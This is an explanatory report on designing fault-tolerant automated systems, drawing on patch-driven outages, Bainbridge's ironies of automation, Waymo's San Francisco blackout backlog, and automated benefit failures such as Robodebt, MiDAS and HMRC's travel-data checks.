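A popular explanation for the outages is that AI has found so many security flaws that organisations now install fixes too quickly to test them. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) presents this most strongly, but its title overstates its evidence, a Washington Sun report that bank and NSA sources had blamed updates meant to protect against AI-assisted attacks. On this account, the updates caused the outages, and AI was a reason for the updates. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) is more cautious, saying that the banks and the NSA "reportedly" made the link.

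Organisations are under pressure to patch quickly. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) cites figures from the security company Qualys showing that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as the previous November. Security researcher Joe Slowik says in HeadTopics' *AI Accelerates Tech Outages Amid Rapid Patching Pressures* that organisations once had some time to check a fix before applying it, but attackers now move so fast that checking may not be an option. Hurried patches therefore quite plausibly contributed to some of the outages. The case is strongest for the NSA and weakest for the ground stop, which has a detailed alternative explanation.

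Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton attributed the outages to many organisations patching and upgrading old systems, but also told Congress there was no indication so far that the outages were related. Both statements can be true if he meant that no single attacker or faulty product connected the outages. In the engineering sense, though, a general rush to install fixes would be a common cause, even if every organisation installed a different fix.

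The cluster of outages may also be due to chance. John Herrman of New York magazine called it a probable "lumpy coincidence", as Mathis (2026) notes in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*. But T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was statistically improbable.

Whether he is right depends on how often such outages normally happen. If newsworthy outages occur independently about once a week, there is a 3 per cent chance that a given year will include a week with six or more. If they occur twice a week, the chance is about 58 per cent. Journalists also report outages more eagerly after the first few, which can make a cluster look larger than it is. Without a consistent count from earlier months, six outages in a week are weak evidence of a shared cause, and the technical records of each failure would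 be far more informative.

### Staged updates

The usual protection against a bad update is to install it on a few machines, watch them, and then continue in larger groups, so that a fault affects a small number of machines before it can affect them all. Without this precaution, a fault can spread widely, as in Cloudflare's outage, when the company distributed the faulty file across its network before anyone understood the problem.

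The ground stop shows a limit of this approach. The FAA was already installing its routers gradually, with about 400 in place and only 69 operational, but a single new installation still disrupted radar and radio across the country. A router at Amarillo, Texas, which the contractor had replaced about three weeks earlier, also malfunctioned that day. A one- or two-week waiting period after that replacement would have ended before the problem appeared.

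Waiting to install a patch also leaves security flaws open for longer. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of stopping every pump a water company owns, and a week's trial on one pump would reveal the problem. If an attack through the unpatched flaw would do as much harm as the bad patch, the trial is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack during that week is below 2 per cent. Attackers who exploit flaws sooner raise that chance, which makes the trial harder to justify even though the patch is no safer.

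Most flaws probably don't need to be patched so quickly. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about one in 73. But it is hard to know in advance which ones attackers will choose. A company can reduce its risk by immediately patching machines that face the internet and testing patches for its pumps before installing them, as long as the pumps are on a network that an attacker can't easily reach.

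### Isolation

Isolation limits how far a fault can spread. L3Harris ended the message flood by disconnecting the El Dorado radio site and the Amarillo radar site from the rest of the network. The FAA also disabled the broadcasting function on the routers that had started the flood and on about 60 similar ones. Engineers can design equipment to isolate faults automatically. For example, a router could ignore a neighbour that sends hundreds of connection requests a second, so that a bad installation would cut off one remote site instead of disturbing 17 control centres.

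The limit has to be high enough for real emergencies. After a power cut, thousands of devices may legitimately try to reconnect at once, and a strict limit would keep some of them offline. Isolation can also be inconvenient in daily work. If the chlorine controller has no connection to the company's office network, a virus in an email can't reach it that way, but an engineer at home can't see the dose either. The company would have to pay someone to be at the works at night, or install a one-way link that sends readings out and lets no commands in.

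### Genuine diversity

Backups that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. At the water works, a useful backup might be a probe that measures chlorine by a different chemical method, at another point in the pipe and with its own power supply. The simple controller also differs more from the first AI than a second AI would, because it doesn't learn from the same river records. Likewise, keyword search gives a shop a more independent backup than another language model would.

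Diversity costs money even when nothing fails, because two kinds of probe need two sets of spare parts and staff have to learn to maintain both. If one design is clearly better, diversity means relying on the worse one some of the time. Different systems also disagree more often than identical ones, and someone has to resolve the disagreements.

Suppose the benefit agency has two models decide each of its 2 million claims a year, and sends a claim to a caseworker when the models disagree about whether the claimant is entitled. Each model is wrong on 2 per cent of claims. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 78,000 claims, and both are wrong on only 800. At 20 minutes a claim, reviewing the disagreements would take about 16 full-time caseworkers.

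If each model shares half its errors with the other, the models disagree on only 40,000 claims, and the agency needs about half as many caseworkers. But both models are now wrong on 20,000 claims, 25 times as many as before, and none of these goes to a caseworker. A manager comparing only staffing costs and rates of agreement would therefore choose the worse arrangement.

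## People as the fallback

Many of the designs described so far hand the hardest cases to a person. A robot that has run out of acceptable actions asks someone to take over by remote control, the water works needs an operator to take samples by hand, and a doubtful benefit claim goes to a caseworker. The argument for this arrangement is short:

1. An AI system will meet situations it can't handle.
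2. People can handle many of those situations.
3. So a system with a person standing by is safe even where its AI is not.

A person can serve as the fallback only if they notice the problem in time, understand it, still have the skill to deal with it and are free to do so. If each of these conditions held independently in 90 per cent of emergencies, all four would hold in only 66 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since a flood at three in the morning makes all four less likely.

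### Noticing in time

Bainbridge (1983) identified most of these problems in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave them the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

One of those tasks is watching the automation. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An operator at the water works would be past that limit for most of an eight-hour shift. Having the operator log the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

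She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but people also adapt to alarms. The water works monitor in the earlier example raises 14 false alarms a day, or about 5,000 a year. If the controller makes one dangerous error in that time, the operator has learned from thousands of cases that alarms mean nothing. But if a monitor almost never sounds, then after years of good service nobody checks whether it still works. In both cases the operator has an understandable reason for relying too much on the AI, so telling staff to be more vigilant probably won't help much.

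Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the dosing pump normally runs at 60 per cent of its top speed, and wear reduces its output at any given speed by one percentage point a day. The controller speeds up the pump to compensate, so the chlorine level stays right for 40 days. Then the pump reaches top speed and the level starts to fall. An operator who watched only the chlorine level would have had no warning, although the pump had been speeding up the whole time.

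For this reason Bainbridge opposes graceful degradation in computers and writes that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Her objection is a good one against a decline that nobody can see, but much weaker against the graded modes at the water works, as long as the control room shows each mode change and the reason for it.

### Understanding the situation

Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. In the earlier timing example, the waterworks had 20 minutes to stop badly dosed water from reaching customers, and its response took up to 15. If the operator first spent another 15 minutes working out what had happened, the response could take 30 minutes and come too late.

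The figure describes the habits of operators in older control rooms, so it is only a rough guide to how long a takeover takes today. But it supports Bainbridge's advice on what to automate. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it without waiting for a person. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can shut it down. If a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will work. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant.

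Operators also struggle to check a machine that is better at the job than they are. A computer can weigh more measurements than a person, and faster, so the operator can't follow each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the company installed the AI because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it.

Remote assistants for driverless cars are also limited because they see the street only through the car's sensors. All seven American companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned for his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A human fallback can therefore introduce an error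 that the machine fails to catch. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, and every company refused to tell Markey how often its assistants intervene.

Markey's staff also worried about transmission delays, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that disclosed them. Such delays matter a great deal if a person is steering remotely, but much less when a stationary car sends a request for help, because the wait for someone to answer can be hundreds of times longer than the delay.

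### Keeping the skill

An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target, corrects too far and overshoots again. Bainbridge warns that an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now perform like an inexperienced operator, because physical skills fade without use. Yet the expert has to take over when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. The next generation of operators may never have acquired the skill.

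The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Detection software marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, on the doctor's screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction, so the software couldn't affect the results directly.

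According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before the change (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. Patients were not randomly assigned, and the two periods fell in different parts of the year. If the centres tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall persisted after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can account only for differences the researchers measured. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may instead have become less attentive when no software was marking the screen.

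The review's search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. Prospective research can settle more of these questions. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial. For now, the Polish result is a good reason to measure unassisted performance but weak evidence about how large the loss is.

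Even if the whole fall were due to AI, clinics might be right to keep the software. If doctors found adenomas in 33 per cent of patients with AI's help, a clinic that used it in more than about 57 per cent of procedures would still find adenomas in more patients overall than before. But when the software was down, patients would be worse off than if the clinic had never bought it.

### The San Francisco blackout

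On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some blocked already congested streets.

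In a timeline for California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It reported no notable problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and in over 96 per cent of cases they eventually drove on by themselves. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

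According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. It considers its records incomplete because staff dealt with emergencies before paperwork.

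Emergency dispatchers had a hotline to Waymo for this situation, as a backup to the remote assistants. They called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March and said the surge in requests had slowed its answers on the hotline as well as its remote assistants.

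Waymo says requests surged only at 5 p.m., but there were warning signs more than two hours earlier. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo that was in the way, and dispatchers started calling the hotline at roughly 3 p.m. Waymo may still be right about the surge, because one blocked road doesn't prove that the whole fleet was in difficulty.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems. Smith, a legal scholar, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so the order in which staff free the cars can matter.

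### A queue for human help

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car asks for help once every 50 minutes, and a staff member takes 30 seconds to answer. The fleet makes 16 requests a minute, which keeps 8 people busy on average. The company has 40 people on duty, so it seems to have plenty to spare.

Then a blackout makes every car send requests ten times as often. The fleet now sends 160 requests a minute, which takes 80 people to answer. The 40 on duty can answer only 80, so the backlog grows by 80 a minute.

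After that, the number of stationary cars grows more slowly, because a waiting car makes no new requests. It reaches about 250 after five minutes and about 350 after ten, then levels off at 400. At that point the 400 cars still moving make 80 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can handle. Each car then alternates between driving for five minutes and waiting for five.

If confusing scenes or blocked streets double the time each answer takes, the same staff can handle only 40 requests a minute. The queue then levels off with 600 cars stationary, each waiting about 15 minutes. That is three-quarters of the fleet, up from half.

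Waymo's actual staffing looks leaner than this, although the comparison is rough. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. At that ratio, 800 cars would have about 19 assistants. Assistants anywhere can help with a surge in one city, and Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) that an exchange typically lasts only seconds. Outsiders can't calculate whether 70 people are enough without knowing how often the cars request help.

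Requesting help whenever its confidence is low is a sensible abstention threshold for a single car, but it becomes a shared cause of failure when hundreds of cars request help from the same staff for the same reason.

### Preparing for a surge

The invented company could keep 80 people on duty, but on an ordinary day 72 of them would have nothing to do. It could call in extra staff instead, but the queue would be close to its maximum within 15 minutes, before most of them had reached a desk. Other employees already in the building could help sooner if they had been trained to answer simple requests.

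Reducing the number of requests works as well as adding people. If the cars had data on the blackout and sent half as many requests, 40 people could just keep up with all 800 cars. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. In the hypothetical queue, the company would have to act on such an alert within a few minutes for it to be much use.

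The company could also take half its cars off the road at the first sign of a surge. Passengers would lose little, because only 400 cars can keep moving in either case. The company could send the other 400 to car parks and side streets instead of leaving them to queue for help wherever they stopped.

Larger disasters need more than this. Smith points out that if the blackout had also cut wireless communications, the cars couldn't have received any help. According to the Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to require backup remote operations, and she and Koopman want further permit requirements for large fleets.

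California has changed its rules since the blackout. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the department had learned of stranded cars only through social media and the news. Companies must now report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, but only if someone has to retrieve or drive them. On that definition, more than 1,500 of the stops on 20 December wouldn't count. (The utilities commission separately collects data on stops of two minutes or more.)

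Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, but a quick answer doesn't free a stalled car that nobody can reach. On 4 July, driverless cars stalled again among the crowds at San Francisco's fireworks. Some reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them because of the traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

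### Practice, displays and places to wait

Bainbridge suggests that operators keep up their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator if that is impractical. The water company could switch off the AI for an hour a week, with the independent shut-off still active, and measure how long the operator takes to bring the dose within limits and keep it there. If this takes 40 minutes, the company learns during a test, rather than in an emergency, that a plan assuming 15 is wrong.

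The company should switch the AI off openly rather than feed operators false outputs to keep them alert, because Bainbridge warns that people stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Exercises can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she says training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Keeping operators competent costs most for very reliable systems, where training seems least necessary, because their operators get less practice in ordinary work than operators of unreliable ones.

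Exercises should include everyone who would be involved. The SFMTA wants robotaxi companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them with public agencies, on the road if the agencies ask. A joint exercise with a few hundred simulated requests and several dispatchers on the phone would probably have shown that the hotline could be overloaded.

A good display can help a person understand the problem faster. When the chlorine controller hands over, the operator's screen could show why it did so, the last trusted dose, what the controller has changed in the past hour and how long the stored water will last. It should plot the pump's speed next to the chlorine level so that a worn pump is easy to see. The most important readings should come from instruments wired directly to the control room, an idea Bainbridge endorses, since operators need them most when the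 computer has failed.

It also helps if a system can wait for a person without doing harm. Smith argues that if a car pauses in a live lane until a person advises it, and a human driver would not have paused that way, the car shouldn't count as able to cope without a human driver. A car that first reaches a minimal risk condition out of the traffic can wait five minutes, or even 15, without blocking an ambulance. The staff still have the same number of requests to answer, but a slow answer does much less harm.

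### People and new situations

One reply is that people are still better than machines at handling situations nobody planned for. Cummings says remote staff exist for the moments when the system doesn't respond as it should. The blackout gives some support for this reply, since police officers directed traffic by hand and firefighters moved cars that were in their way. Bainbridge, despite her criticism, also expected automated plants to keep needing people.

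The reply is a good reason to keep people involved, but it concerns only the second premise of the argument, that people can handle what the AI can't. A remote assistant who could judge any junction in the city correctly still couldn't judge 160 a minute. People's ability to improvise also depends on knowledge they gain from routine work, which AI takes over first. So the reply is strongest for people who still do some of the work themselves and have time to think.

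That suggests automating the urgent step and leaving the unfamiliar work to a person. At the water works, the valve would close automatically when the dose went wrong. Stored water would then give the operator up to eight hours to find the cause, call a colleague and decide how to restart the plant.

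## Why failure in public services changes the design

The water works can shut down and use its stored water while an operator looks for the fault. Many benefit claimants have no such reserve, and a claimant is often the first person to notice that a decision is wrong. The argument for designing public services differently goes like this:

1. People who use a public service often can't get it elsewhere.
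2. The law entitles them to it.
3. Many of them have little money or time to absorb an error.
4. One rule can affect everyone whose circumstances match it.
5. The person harmed usually has to get the error corrected.
6. So a public service has to limit the harm from its own failures, because the people who use it can't easily do so themselves.

### Five design requirements

People who have no other provider need the service to continue during a failure, so it has to be fail-operational. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) largely achieved this after it detected a cyber-attack on 26 November 2026. It took several online services down as a precaution, including the one for Universal Credit, a benefit that 8.4 million people were receiving in August. But regular payments continued, according to the DWP's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises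 Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack* reports that the minister said the department cleared payments several days in advance. The department also promised to backdate delayed claims and not to penalise anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack. Some people said their money hadn't arrived, though the department found no sign that the attack was responsible. The Universal Credit platform was back within a week, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*.

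Kensington and Chelsea Council in London coped less well with a cyber attack a year earlier. In the first week of February 2026, it paid private and housing association tenants about £10 million in housing benefit owed since 24 November, according to its *Housing Benefit update after the cyber attack* (2026). Some tenants had therefore gone about ten weeks without the benefit.

When people are legally entitled to a service, the agency should give them *notice and reasons* for its decisions. A claimant has a right to challenge a wrong refusal, but can't use that right without knowing what the agency decided and why. A claimant who is told "our records show you earned £1,700 in March" can reply with a payslip for £1,200, but one who is told only "your circumstances have changed" doesn't know what to dispute.

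People with little financial margin need a *manual route*, meaning a member of staff they can reach by phone or in person who has the authority to pay them quickly. This is expensive to staff. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři s pomocí AI ochromili britské úřady. Vláda neví, kdy obnoví služby* reports that the DWP moved another 1,400 employees from their usual work to its phones after the attack. A union also wanted every jobcentre to close, because staff couldn't carry out security checks without some of the computer systems. The same failure therefore affected both the online service and its fallback.

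Because one rule can affect a whole population, an agency needs limits on batch size, much like the staged updates that protect against a bad patch. These limits work only if the agency checks the outcome of each batch. If it waits for 1,000 complaints before investigating, smaller batches harm the same number of people over a longer period.

Finally, agencies need *fast reversal* because correcting an error burdens the claimant, who may have to collect bank statements, wait on the phone and borrow money in the meantime. The agency can shorten this process by checking its own records first, and by restoring a payment as soon as an error looks likely rather than waiting for the last document.

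### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, used rule-based automation, not modern AI. It spread people's annual income from tax records evenly across the year and compared the fortnightly average with the income they reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim.

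The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

Robodebt is a good test of the batch limit. It sent out about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to carry out around 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the aim was to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually did in a year. In eight weeks, a faulty rule produced 160,000 letters, compared with the roughly 3,000 it would have produced at the old pace.

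The scheme's design also left recipients to correct its errors. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* explains that the scheme's main savings came from making recipients supply information that the department used to request from employers. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that some people couldn't reply because of disability or distress, and that the scheme applied its protections for vulnerable people inconsistently.

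The scheme's clearest failure was that it was not reversed quickly. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging, but each successful appeal corrected only one person's debt, and the same rule kept producing others. The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019, and it reduced the affected debts to zero in 2020, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

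A review that checks whether software follows its rules can't detect that a rule is unlawful, and an early official review of the Robodebt scheme missed this problem. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the system's usability and transparency, and said in *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems. But according to Computerworld, the ombudsman was also satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

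Continuity is the one requirement that Robodebt hardly tests, because the scheme mainly demanded money back and didn't stop current payments.

### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, another rule-based system, to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found that 93 per cent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

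That percentage does not apply to all 53,633 cases. The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations in cases that MiDAS decided without human backup. It then reviewed about 28,000 more cases in which people had played some part, and these had a lower but still significant error rate, according to Government Technology. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the total at about 40,000. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, but not nearly enough.

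The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency using MiDAS hadn't properly notified the people it accused of fraud, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This kept the number of appeals down. The auditor also found that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. That should have alarmed the agency, although it doesn't prove that 92 per cent of all the findings were wrong, since people with a strong case are more likely to appeal.

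Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The Ford School reports that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Britain's check of travel records

A more recent British case has unusually detailed official figures. It involved data matching followed by decisions by staff, so it isn't an AI failure either. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. In 2025 it used flight records to look for claimants who had moved abroad. It suspended payments to the people it flagged before asking them for proof of residence.

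The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains what went wrong. In a pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that a claimant still worked in Britain, which removed about one match in eight. HMRC no longer began with this check in the main rollout, because the experienced staff weren't available and it considered the check too hard for temporary staff. For travel to most European countries, it also sent people a 14-page form with more than 70 questions that it had not tested.

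HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October. Its chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament in September 2026 that about 14,400 of those claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39 per cent, were not. Child Benefit had therefore stopped for more eligible families than ineligible ones.

The errors were more common in Northern Ireland, where the travel data could show a person flying out but not coming home through Dublin and across the land border. Of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated there, 744 (90 per cent) were eligible.

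HMRC did start the rollout slowly, opening about 220 to 430 enquiries a week until mid-September. By then it had opened about 2,000 but completed only about 240. It increased the pace anyway, and in the week of 20 October it opened 5,240. If it had kept to 300 a week until then, it would have suspended payments to about 2,400 eligible families instead of about 14,400, assuming the same error rate.

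Completed cases can also mislead if an agency judges a batch too early. Only 8 per cent of closed cases were ineligible at the end of November, but 41 per cent were by the end of February. Eligible people had sent in their evidence, while HMRC had taken longer to close the cases of people who turned out to be ineligible. A batch therefore needs to be nearly complete before anyone uses it to justify a larger one.

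HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of seeing the problem. When it restarted the enquiries in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to reply before suspending anything, restored the check of tax records and opened only 50 enquiries a week. Almost half of the claimants in the 650 or so cases it had closed by late July were ineligible. This is an improvement, but more than half of those investigated had still done nothing wrong.

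### Automatic stops, and a trial of machine learning

A change in New Zealand law required many beneficiaries to confirm their circumstances every year, and payments stopped by default if staff hadn't processed the forms. More people than expected replied, many of them by post, and staff couldn't keep up, so people who had replied still lost payments. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m*, this stopped 2,460 main benefits and 11,990 supplementary ones. Automatic emails warning of suspension prompted more people to contact the ministry, which added to the backlog.

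The same law wrongly stopped winter energy payments to 16,720 pensioners and veterans. A front-line staff member raised the problem on 30 April, but managers replied that the system was working as the law intended, and senior leaders didn't hear about it until 13 August, 15 weeks later.

In Australia, Parliament changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling payments. The agencies didn't update their software, which went on cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that quality checks missed this for more than two years. This resembles distribution shift, except that the law changed rather than the physical environment.

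None of these systems used a learned model to make decisions. They are good evidence about how agencies handle wrong outputs, but not about how often AI would produce them. The DWP has begun testing machine learning to choose which Universal Credit claims staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. Even if the model doubled that share, 58 of every 100 people it selected would be receiving the right amount. Selection for review is therefore a weak reason to stop anyone's money, and the department says its staff will make all decisions.

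The group also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people from outside the UK. A small random sample of reviews would help the department check for this by showing how common errors are in each demographic group when no model chooses the cases.

### The safe state of a benefit decision

Suppose the benefit system flags 1,000 existing claims of £100 a week as uncertain, and 600 of the claimants are entitled, about the same share as in HMRC's first rollout. The agency could write to the claimants and wait eight weeks for their evidence. Or it could refer the claims to caseworkers, who search other public records and decide within three weeks, at an extra cost of £20 a claim. Either way, it has to choose whether to keep paying in the meantime.

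| What the agency does | Paid to people who aren't entitled | Weeks that entitled households go without payment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps paying and waits for evidence | £320,000 | 0 |
| Suspends payment and waits for evidence | £0 | 4,800 |
| Keeps paying and refers the claim | £120,000 | 0 |
| Suspends payment and refers the claim | £0 | 1,800 |

Referring a claim to staff isn't a safe state by itself, because the claimant may be unable to buy food while waiting. But it reduces the harm from either paying or withholding money during the wait. For an extra £20,000 in staff time, referral cuts wrongful payments by £200,000 if claimants are paid while they wait, or spares entitled households 3,000 weeks without money if they aren't.

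If the agency eventually recovers half of any wrongful payments, continuing payments during a referral costs it £60,000. Suspending them causes 1,800 weeks of hardship, so suspension is better only if the average harm is less than about £33 a week. The agency will backdate the missing money, so the harm is what happens before it arrives, such as loan interest, missed meals or an eviction. If one week in 200 leads to an eviction that does £20,000 of harm, evictions alone bring the average to £100 a week.

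The answer changes when a claimant is very unlikely to be entitled. If the harm is £100 a week, the agency should suspend payment only when the chance of entitlement is below one third, by the same comparison of costs that sets the threshold for abstention. The harm would be lower for a small payment to a family with savings, so the agency could suspend it on weaker evidence. It should wait for stronger evidence before suspending a disabled person's only income.

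Continued payment can also harm recipients, because someone who made an honest mistake would owe £800 after eight weeks, compared with £300 after three. The letter should explain this and let people pause their payments if they think they may not be entitled to them.

For an existing claim, then, the safe state is usually to keep paying the last amount the agency properly verified while a caseworker decides. This resembles the hold mode at the water works, but the deadline has to work differently. If the agency runs out of time, it should pass the claim to a more senior caseworker and keep paying. Otherwise its backlog harms claimants, as it did in New Zealand, although only the agency can hire more staff. If the claimant doesn't reply, the agency can eventually suspend payment, but it should first try a phone call or a text, since the claimant may be ill or the letter may have been lost.

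Other services would need different defaults. A model that sorts emergency calls could treat a call as urgent when it is unsure, as long as this doesn't take ambulances away from calls that are clearly urgent. A hospital whose model was unsure about a patient could leave the patient's place in the queue unchanged until a nurse looked at the case. A city chatbot that was unsure whether a resident needed a permit could show the official rule and a phone number, and the city could agree not to fine anyone who relied on a wrong answer from the chatbot.

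### New claims and the harm of delay

A new claim has no earlier payment to continue, so both delaying and paying carry risks. In April 2020, Michigan's unemployment agency told the governor's office that it had to choose between delaying payments and risking overpayments. It paid quickly, and auditors later estimated that it had overpaid $3.9 billion on pandemic claims, according to WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021).

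In December 2022 the agency also had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and hadn't paid the claims in nearly 80 per cent of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those roughly 640,000 cases were surely fraudulent, but the honest claimants among them had to wait too.

A surge in demand can overload caseworkers, as it did Waymo's remote assistants, which is a strong objection to any design that sends every doubtful case to a person. The agency could instead confirm the claimant's identity, make a small provisional payment within days and leave the rest of the claim for a caseworker. If it pays £50 a week for up to four weeks, it can lose at most £200 on each false claim. Criminals who file 100,000 claims under stolen names could still take up to £20 million, so the identity check has to come first.

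### Appeals as a form of fault tolerance

An appeal can detect an error in a benefit system and start a recovery, as a second probe can at a water works. By itself it is a poor detector, because the person harmed must know about the error and have the energy to fight it. Suppose a faulty rule cuts payments to 10,000 households. If a tenth of them appeal and 90 per cent of those win, the appeals correct 900 cases and leave 9,100 households with the wrong amount.

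A better design treats each successful appeal as a report of a possible fault:

1. The agency restores the claimant's payment.
2. It checks whether the cause was specific to that case or lies in a rule or a data source.
3. If the cause is shared, it stops applying the rule.
4. It finds every other decision that used the rule and corrects them without waiting for those people to appeal.

The agency can take the last step only if it records which data and which version of the rule or model produced each decision. New Zealand's ministry couldn't at first say how many people had lost payments, because the information was in individual files, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*. HMRC did better, running a simplified check of tax records across its open enquiries and automatically restoring 5,327 payments by mid-November.

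The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies have a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended that they stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise, and that they publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

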